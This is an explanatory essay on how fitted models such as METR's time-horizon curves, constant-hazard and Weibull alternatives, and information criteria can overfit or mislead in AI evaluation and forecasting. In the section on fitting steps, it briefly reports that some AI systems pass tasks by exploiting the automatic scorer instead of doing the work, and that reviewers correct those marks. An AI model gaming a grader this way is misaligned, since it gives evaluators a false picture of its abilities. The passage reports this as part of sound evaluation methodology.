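# Overfitting and Spurious Signal in Fitted Models for AI Evaluation and Forecasting

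## How a score or forecast is fitted to outcomes

A fitted model is an equation with adjustable numbers that an analyst has set so that its results come close to recorded outcomes. Many figures about the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many forecasts of those abilities, come from fitted models. The approach is old and often works well, but it can fail in ways that are hard to see in the final number. The equation may match chance features of the data used to fit it and so predict new data less accurately, which statisticians call overfitting. The relationship it appears to reveal may also be a spurious signal, produced by chance, a long search for patterns or the calculation itself.

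METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes a chart of AI systems' 50% time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, both AI researchers and Wall Street investors follow the chart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figure was about 12 hours. METR estimated this by giving the system software tasks of many lengths, recording its passes and failures, fitting a curve to them and finding where the curve crossed 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the interval around the estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the data were compatible with anything from an afternoon's work to well over a week's. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in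 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast the chart with Moore's law, which tracks a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that a better analysis can improve.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of these estimates, corrects some common misreadings. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a system works unattended for 12 hours. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system has an even chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI system with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

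### The steps of fitting

To fit a model, an analyst chooses an outcome to predict, the inputs to predict it from, the type of equation that connects them (the functional form), and a measure of error. A computer then searches for the coefficients (the adjustable numbers in the equation) that make the error smallest. The analyst uses the fitted equation to calculate a score or forecast.

METR has each system attempt each of 228 tasks several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some systems pass by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, so the marks still depend partly on human judgement. Reviewers look at suspicious runs and sometimes change the mark.

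The only input is the time a person needs for the task. METR pays software engineers to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, so an expert's value is used instead. Measurements are most often missing for the long tasks, which matter most for the strongest systems. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

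For the functional form METR chose an S-shaped curve:

p = sigmoid(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the system solves a task, t is the human time for the task and ln is the natural logarithm. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. METR estimates the coefficients h and β separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and sigmoid(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

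A little algebra turns the equation into p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to work by hand. Take h = 60 minutes and β = 1. At 15 minutes the ratio t/h is one quarter, and p = 1 / 1.25, or 80%. At 60 minutes p is 50%, and at 240 minutes it is 1 / 5, or 20%. Other slopes leave the 50% horizon where it is and move everything else:

| Slope β | Success at 15 min | Success at 60 min | Success at 240 min | 80% time horizon |
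|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 3.75 min |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 15 min |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 6% | 30 min |

The last column comes from solving the equation for t at p = 80%, which gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ eightfold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

By choosing this form, METR assumes that each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether from 1 to 2 minutes or from 8 to 16 hours. With β = 1, each doubling halves the odds. The fitting procedure does not establish that this assumption is true, and Nguyen and Fithian dispute it for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

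The measure of error determines which wrong predictions affect the fit most. METR chooses the coefficients that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. This in effect gives each attempt a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. If the curve puts success at 80%, the penalty for a failure is 1.6. If it puts success at 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9. With the squared difference between prediction and result, the penalties would be 0.64 and just under 1. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore shift METR's whole curve, though they would hardly matter under squared error. METR also reduces the weight of tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

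Estimating the coefficients also involves choices. Until March 2026, METR's program added a penalty on large values of β, a form of regularisation, which pulls coefficients towards a fixed value (here zero) to reduce overfitting. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. METR classed it as a mistake and removed it, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, even though the systems' recorded passes and failures had not changed.

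A forecast usually requires a second fit, with the systems' release dates as the input and their estimated horizons as the outcomes. The analyst then extends the fitted line to a future date. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, did this in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. By early March, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had appeared. Cotra did not take that figure literally but already thought the forecast was much too low.

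One common use of fitting in AI is the trend over time, which relates a capability or a cost to the date. Scaling laws relate a system's error or performance to its size, training data or the computing power that went into it. Capability scales, such as the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combine results from many tests into a single number for each system. Preference scorers learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, then score answers that nobody has judged.

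### Residuals, errors and extrapolation

A residual is the difference between an observed outcome and the fitted prediction for it. Suppose a system passes 7 of 8 attempts at a 15-minute task, 4 of 8 at a 60-minute task and 1 of 8 at a 240-minute task. The curve with h = 60 and β = 1 predicts 80%, 50% and 20%, which leaves residuals of +7.5, 0 and −7.5 percentage points. Raising β to 1.4 changes the predictions to 87%, 50% and 13% and reduces the residuals nearly to zero. In-sample error is error on the data used to fit the curve, as in this example.

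The analyst then tests both curves on a 120-minute task that was not used in the fitting. The system passes 3 of 8 attempts, or 37.5%. The first curve predicts 33% and misses by 4 points, while the steeper curve predicts 27% and misses by 10. Error on data kept out of the fitting is called held-out error, and the steeper curve has more of it despite its smaller in-sample error. Eight attempts at one task are weak evidence about which slope is right, but only the held-out comparison resembles how people use a fitted model, which is to predict something new.

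*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a small independent reanalysis of METR's real data, reports an average squared difference of 0.12 between the probabilities METR's curve predicts and the actual results, measured on test data left out of the fit. Predicting 50% for every task would score 0.25. The curve therefore helps predict which tasks a system will solve, but it leaves much of the variation between tasks unexplained.

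R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the fitted equation accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and their average. A value of 1 means that the equation passes through every point, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average each time. The same reanalysis gives an R-squared of 0.92 for the trend in 50% horizons over time. In its usual form, R-squared is an in-sample quantity, which means it measures how closely the line follows the points used to fit it and doesn't measure how well the line predicts new points.

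Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the data used for fitting. Every forecast from a trend over time extrapolates, and scores can too, though less visibly. METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are no observations. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This difficulty has grown as AI systems have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

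### What the error bars leave out

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. This range shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had assembled other tasks of the same kind. It often extends a factor of two in either direction, and METR treats this variation as the largest source of uncertainty.

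However, every round reuses the same functional form, measure of error and human times, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about any of them. Ordinary error bars in most fields have the same limitation, because they describe only the uncertainty that remains if the analyst's choices are assumed to be correct.

The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. One simulation suggested that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the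 uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, which widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR also averages only successful human attempts, and taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28–47%. Since one correction lowers the horizons and the other raises them, it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

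METR tried other reasonable choices, including different success curves, and most of them lowered the recent 50% horizons. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the model's high scores on a group of five tasks. The alternative estimates generally stayed inside the published intervals. This is some reassurance, but an estimate can change a lot and still fall within an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

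The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. Nguyen and Fithian formally define a time horizon for a system and a population of tasks together, so the same system has different horizons on different work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon at roughly three hours or a little less, though they were in use months after METR's 12-hour estimate. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as evidence that METR's chart badly misleads people about current capabilities. This seems right as a warning against applying the chart to everyday research. It is weaker as a criticism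 of the estimate itself, because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and has found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

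## Derived models and fitted models

METR's S-shaped curve is a fitted model whose equation METR chose without deriving it. An analyst can instead build a derived model by stating assumptions about how an AI system succeeds or fails at a task, then working out which equation follows from them before looking at any outcomes.

Many models combine derivation and fitting. From most derived to most fitted, the analyst may derive both the equation and its coefficients, derive the equation and fit the coefficients, choose an equation without deriving it and fit the coefficients, or use a search to find both.

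### From full derivation to search

Proper scoring rules have no fitted parameters. A scoring rule penalizes forecasters based on the probability they stated and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), in 1950 Brier became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

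The proof that this rule is proper is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. The event happens with probability q, for a penalty of (1 − p)², and otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. This is not true if the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so then expects a penalty of 0.42, but could reduce it to 0.30 by reporting 100%.

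Other rules are also proper, so some choice remains. One is the logarithmic penalty, which METR in effect minimises when it fits its curves by maximum likelihood. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose nine of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event 99.9% has a better average Brier score than one who gave each 60% (0.10 against 0.18), but a worse logarithmic score (0.69 against 0.55). Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that requiring four desirable properties together leaves only Brier's rule, apart from changes of scale. Unlike most derived equations, scoring rules follow from a requirement on the score, not from an assumption about the world, so no outcome can refute them, although the requirement may be the wrong one for a given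 purpose.

More often, the analyst derives the equation and fits its coefficients. Some theorists do this for scaling laws, and a few also derive the exponent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, did it for the accuracy of language models on long, repetitive tasks, such as adding two numbers of c digits. They assume that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, the part that picks out the relevant earlier text. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong symbol. They also assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that their typical size grows in proportion to c. The resulting equation has two coefficients: r, which reflects the rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

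accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The assumptions produce the level stretch followed by a steep fall, and the data determine only where the fall begins and how steep it is.

METR estimates its time horizons by choosing an equation for an S-shaped curve and fitting its coefficients. METR has no theory of failure that implies this curve, and it could have used another smooth falling curve instead.

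In the remaining group, the equation is found by search. In symbolic regression, for example, a program assembles many candidate equations from simple building blocks and keeps those that match the data well without becoming too long. Isotonic regression, one of the alternatives in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), doesn't need a compact equation. It searches for the closest match among all curves that never rise as tasks get longer. An analyst who tries a dozen equations by hand and publishes the best one has also searched, though readers may not be able to tell.

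### A constant chance of failure

AI agents' success on long tasks is a good case for comparing the approaches, because researchers have applied both derived and chosen curves to the same METR data. The derived curve comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which uses survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. Ord assumes that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task when progress is measured in minutes of human working time.

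Suppose an agent has a chance ε of failing in each such minute, whatever happened before, and that any failure ruins the task. To complete a task of t minutes, it must get through t minutes in a row, which has probability (1 − ε)^t. Let h be the task length at which this probability is one half. Then 1 − ε = 2^(−1/h), and the probability of success, S(t), is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same equation. h is both the agent's half-life and its 50% time horizon. A half-life of 60 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.1% per minute.

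The curve does not depend on how one divides the work. One 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This explains how an agent can manage a day's work but not two days'. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Since h is the only coefficient, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best system, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. Ord also drew the curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve,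 although it has one coefficient per agent instead of two.

Human results did not follow the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic slip that understates the mismatch. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the human curve might combine results from people of different ability.

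### The Weibull reanalysis

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step up from a constant hazard in survival analysis:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The extra coefficient, k, is the shape parameter. When k is 1, the equation reduces to Ord's. When k is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it does for machines that wear out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. At k = 0.6, the hazard an hour into a task is about 40% of the hazard six minutes in.

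Hamilton estimated a shape below 1 for every system, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. Each curve scored better for seven systems.

In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Ord was convinced because the Weibull curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every system. If the hazard were constant and this extra parameter were only matching noise, some estimates should have been above 1. Ord did not regard the Weibull curve's better fit as decisive, because a curve that includes another as a special case can always fit at least as well.

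This is a good argument against noise, but a weaker argument that the hazard falls within a task. The systems attempted largely the same tasks, so any feature of those tasks that pushes the estimated shape below 1 for one system would tend to do so for the others.

### Three curves and the 99% horizon

These curves matter most for high reliability. Many uses of AI agents need success rates far above 50%, and METR's data contain little direct evidence about them. For a system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the 99% horizons are:

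- constant hazard: 60 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.87 minutes, or 52 seconds
- Weibull with k = 0.6: 60 × (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/0.6) = 0.05 minutes, or 3 seconds
- logistic with β = 1: 60 × (1/0.99 − 1) = 0.61 minutes, or 36 seconds

The table gives the same curves' success rates at other task lengths.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 98% |
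| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 240 minutes | 6% | 20% | 20% |

Results on four-hour tasks can distinguish the constant-hazard curve, which predicts 6% success, from the other two, which predict about 20%. The Weibull and logistic curves are much harder to separate because they never differ by more than 4 percentage points between 30 minutes and four hours. Distinguishing 63% from 67% with reasonable confidence would take about 800 independent attempts, and METR typically makes eight per task.

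In practice the difficulty is greater, because the analyst fits both curves to the data. Reducing β to 0.83 gives the logistic curve the same slope at 60 minutes as the Weibull curve. Their predictions for a 30-minute task then differ by less than one percentage point, but the 99% horizon is still 14 seconds for the logistic curve and 3 seconds for the Weibull. The curves differ on short tasks because the chance of failure falls at different rates as tasks get shorter. With the coefficients in the table, reducing a small chance of failure tenfold requires a task about 10 times shorter under the logistic curve and about 46 times shorter under the Weibull curve. Results near 50% provide almost no information about these rates. Results on very short tasks could, but those tasks may differ in kind from tasks that take an hour.

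Ord reports that, with the coefficients fitted to METR's data, the Weibull 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but regards the 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. The fit does not show which curve is right, so a reader who needs a 99% horizon has to rely on a view about how agents fail.

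### Whether derived models are safer

The argument for preferring derived models in general has three premises, each partly true: derived models have fewer free coefficients, analysts can check their assumptions separately, and they give better grounds for extrapolation.

A model with fewer coefficients is less able to fit noise, which was part of Ord's original case. But an analyst can reduce the number of coefficients without a theory of failure. The most accurate curve in METR's comparison on task families left out of the fit was a logistic with a single slope for all systems. For 20 systems, it needs 21 coefficients instead of 40, nearly as large a reduction as Ord's. A derived model can also have as many coefficients as a fitted one, since Raju and Netrapalli's equation has two, as METR's does. Removing a coefficient can also make predictions worse. Ord's curve in effect fixes k at 1.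 If 0.6 describes the tasks better, the curve will predict 6% success where the true rate is 20%, and more data will not correct the error.

The strongest of the three premises is that assumptions can be checked separately. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived a relation much like Ord's, with steps in place of minutes. If a model gets each step right with a constant, independent probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693.

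Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumption of constant accuracy directly. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, and even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. To find the cause, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. The experiment showed that the assumption was false for one group of models and identified a cause, which a curve fitted to overall success rates could not have done.

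Separate assumptions also help explain why a prediction fails. Raju and Netrapalli tested their equation on eight tasks and three AI systems with about 200,000 prompts. It usually matched the results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They had assumed that a system uses the same procedure at every length and suspected that this was false here, so they wrote a prompt that forced Gemini to follow one fixed method. Gemini's accuracy then followed the equation's curve.

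However, such checks cannot test some assumptions. Ord's derivation treats a 30-minute task as equivalent to the first 30 minutes of a longer one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and notes that METR's data cannot test it because they never include the same task at two lengths. Tests on simpler tasks provide only partial evidence, since an agent that loses track of a running total may fail in quite different ways when it writes software.

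A derived equation applies beyond the data if its assumptions still hold there, which is a better reason to trust an extrapolation than a curve that looks right within the observed range. But the assumptions can fail outside that range. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on addition suggest that a system may change its method as problems get longer. A constant hazard that described one-hour tasks perfectly would still give the wrong 99% horizon if agents failed one-minute tasks for other reasons, such as misreading the instructions.

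A derived equation can have a single coefficient and correct algebra and still be badly wrong, as a well-known argument about language models shows. If each token (the small unit of text a model produces) has an independent chance e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With e at one in a thousand, a model would produce 10,000 correct tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reject the premise that every token carries the same independent risk. They argue that long outputs depend on a small number of consequential decisions. If that number grows slowly, reliability declines much more slowly than the equation predicts, and if it stops growing, reliability stops declining. Raju and Netrapalli also found that a formula of this type fitted their data poorly.

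Deriving a model reduces the risk of matching noise but increases the risk of relying on a false assumption. More data of the same kind reduces only the first risk. I would trust a derived curve more than a chosen one if someone had tested its main assumptions on the kind of task in question. Otherwise, I would not trust it much more.

### From a good fit to a mechanism

In a 2025 essay, Ord also reasoned from the fit back to the mechanism. Ord took the match between a constant hazard and the results as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. This inference is much less secure than the derivation because different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

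In their work on repetitive tasks, Raju and Netrapalli had to decide whether errors accumulate independently, so that their typical size grows with the square root of the task's length, or together, so that it grows in proportion to the length. Both versions fitted comparably well, and Raju and Netrapalli chose proportional growth because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret. The close fit of their equation therefore does not show how the errors accumulate.

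The main difficulty with METR's data is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 20 minutes on half the tasks and 180 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 46%. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the rate on two-hour tasks would be the square of this, or 21%. The actual average is 32%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier group. An analyst who fitted one curve to the averages would conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on, even though it is constant on every task.

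A smoother mixture gives METR's equation. If hazard rates across tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is exactly 1 / (1 + t/h), the logistic curve with β = 1. METR chose its curve without a theory of failure, but the curve can also be derived from constant hazards. Ord had mentioned the effect of mixing tasks in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves more generally that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, can come from tasks with constant hazards. Tasks on which the hazard rises can produce the same curves. Hamilton's estimates, however precise, therefore do not show that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. They still count against Ord's original equation as a description of the whole set of tasks, because that equation gives each agent a single half-life.

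Repeated attempts at the same task can also help test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two attempts at a 30-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a 60-minute task with the same hazard. The rate of double successes at a given task length should therefore match the rate of single successes at twice that length, even if hazard rates vary between tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, the matching length is more than twice as long, and if it rises, the matching length is less than twice as long.

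Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases and found no system whose 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For the leading systems, the median estimates correspond to factors of about 1.3 in the older release and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. When Zhao used only pairs of attempts from separate batches in the older release, the intervals for all five leading systems lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. Results were less consistent in the newer release, where this was true for three of the five leading systems that allowed the same comparison. It was true for none of ten systems when Zhao used all pairs of attempts and only tasks with measured human times.

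The test itself assumes that attempts at a task are independent given the task's difficulty, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. If attempts launched together tend to succeed or fail together for reasons other than difficulty, the hazard can wrongly appear to rise, so Zhao compared separate batches.

Even a factor below two need not mean that agents get worse as they work. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, double successes would be as common as single ones and the factor would be exactly one, whatever happened during the attempts. GPT-5's all-or-nothing record on many tasks near its time horizon partly fits this pattern. Zhao therefore leaves open whether the hazard rises within a task or the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need for them. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have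 to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

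## Overfitting, and when a coefficient is worth estimating

Ord's curve has one coefficient for each AI system, while METR's has two. An extra coefficient lets a curve follow real features of the data that a simpler curve would miss, but it also increases the risk of overfitting, in which in-sample error falls while held-out error rises. For linear regression, a short calculation gives both errors.

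### In-sample and held-out error

Linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. Suppose an analyst has n observations and p coefficients, the equation has the right form, and each outcome also contains independent random noise with variance s² (its average squared size). The analyst chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals smallest. The average squared errors to expect are then

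- in-sample: s²(1 − p/n)
- on fresh outcomes at the same inputs: s²(1 + p/n)

When a model with p coefficients is fitted to n outcomes whose noise has variance s², each coefficient lowers the in-sample mean squared error by s²/n on average, because it fits some of the noise. Fitting that noise also moves the equation away from the true relationship, which raises the average error on fresh outcomes by the same s²/n, because their noise is new. The expected gap between the two errors is therefore 2s²p/n.

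In a hypothetical example, three analysts model the capability scores of 14 AI systems as a function of release date. The true trend is a straight line, and s² is 1. The first analyst fits a line, which has two coefficients. The second fits a sixth-degree polynomial, which has seven coefficients and can change direction up to five times. The third fits a polynomial flexible enough to pass through every point.

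| Equation | Coefficients | In-sample error | Error on fresh outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 7 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Thirteenth-degree polynomial | 14 | 0 | 2.00 |

Judged by in-sample error, the sixth-degree polynomial looks much better than the line. On fresh outcomes its error is 31% higher.

The five extra coefficients would be worth estimating if the true trend were curved enough. Let b² be the average squared distance between the true curve and the closest straight line. The curvature adds b² to both of the line's errors, so a polynomial that can match the curve predicts better once b² exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. The same equation can therefore overfit one dataset and suit another with less noise or more observations.

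These formulas apply to new outcomes at the old inputs, but a forecast is for a new date. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) distinguishes the two settings and notes that much of the classical theory assumes fixed inputs. The difference can be very large when extrapolating. If the 14 systems appeared a month apart, the expected squared error of a forecast seven months after the last system is 1.9 for the line and about 418,000 for the sixth-degree polynomial. Although the polynomial's residuals look excellent, its typical forecast error is about 650 times the typical size of the noise.

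### Penalties for extra coefficients

Since the average gap is 2s²p/n, an analyst can estimate the error on fresh outcomes by adding that amount to the in-sample error. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) generalises this idea, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a different penalty:

- AIC = 2p − 2 ln L
- BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

L is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the observed data, and lower values of AIC and BIC are better. If the noise follows a bell curve with known variance s², −2 ln L is the sum of squared residuals divided by s², plus a constant. AIC adds 2p to this, and multiplying the result by s²/n gives the in-sample error plus 2s²p/n, again up to a constant. AIC therefore ranks equations by their estimated error on fresh outcomes. BIC instead ranks them approximately by how probable they are given the data, and it penalizes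 each coefficient more than AIC does when there are eight or more observations.

In the example, the sum of squared residuals averages 12 for the line and 7 for the sixth-degree polynomial. AIC averages 16 for the line and 21 for the polynomial, and BIC averages 17.3 and 25.5, so the line is better on average by both criteria. Chance can still reverse the order in a single dataset, and an analyst would wrongly choose the polynomial about one time in 13 with AIC and about one time in 46 with BIC. If the larger model adds only one useless coefficient, the error rate for AIC is 16% at any sample size. For BIC it is 10% with 14 observations and below 1% with 1,000.

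Penalties for extra coefficients matter only when the models being compared have different numbers of them. METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve that Gus Hamilton fitted to the same data both have two coefficients per system, so the penalties cancelled in Hamilton's comparison and BIC measured only which curve fit the data better.

### Where counting coefficients misleads

The number of coefficients is a good measure of flexibility for ordinary least squares, but not for fitting methods in general. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, start from an older measure, the effective degrees of freedom:

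df = (1/s²) × the sum, over all observations, of the covariance between an outcome and its own fitted value

The effective degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the sum, over the observations, of how much each prediction would rise if its own outcome had been one unit higher by chance. For least squares, df equals p, the number of fitted coefficients. For any method, the expected gap between in-sample squared error and squared error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is 2s²df/n, where s² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. This result is known as Efron's optimism theorem.

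Regularisation reduces df without removing any coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1), this multiplies every least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λ). With 14 observations and λ = 14, each coefficient shrinks by half, so seven coefficients use 3.5 df instead of 7. The gap between training and test error falls from 1 to 0.5. But shrinkage also biases the predictions, and more so the further the true coefficients are from zero.

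Many neural networks have more coefficients than observations, match their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Degrees of freedom, the classical measure of complexity, cannot explain this, because it equals the number of observations for every model that matches the data exactly, whether the model predicts well or badly. Patil and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 observations and between 1 and 300 inputs. As the number of inputs grows, the error at new inputs falls, climbs to a peak near 100 inputs, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The best-predicting model has more than 100 inputs. With that many inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients match the data exactly, and the method selects the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is an implicit form of regularisation. Patil and colleagues propose a measure of complexity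 based on error at new inputs, and by that measure the best model is relatively simple.

The parameter count p can also greatly understate a model's flexibility. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) presents a smooth function with a single coefficient that can reproduce any dataset as closely as one likes, by storing the data in the coefficient's digits. Storing 14 values to three digits each takes a coefficient at least 42 digits long. AIC would add a penalty of only 2 for this coefficient, yet the function's prediction for a fifteenth value would be worthless. A more common problem is that p doesn't account for any search among equations before the final fit.

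### Four problems that resemble overfitting

Overfitting decreases with more observations, and testing on held-out data from the same source will reveal it. A model that fits equally well can also fail in other ways that more observations don't reduce and this kind of test doesn't detect.

A model with the wrong functional form can predict badly even when the data have no noise. Suppose a benchmark score follows sigmoid(t) exactly, and an analyst has a million observations from t = −1 to t = 1, where the score rises from 27% to 73%. A straight line can fit all of them to within one percentage point. At t = 3, the line predicts 122%, but the true score is 95%. More data from the same range would not help, and the line would also fit held-out data from that range closely. A plot of the residuals would show a smooth wave instead of random scatter, but a few percentage points of noise in the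 scores could hide the wave.

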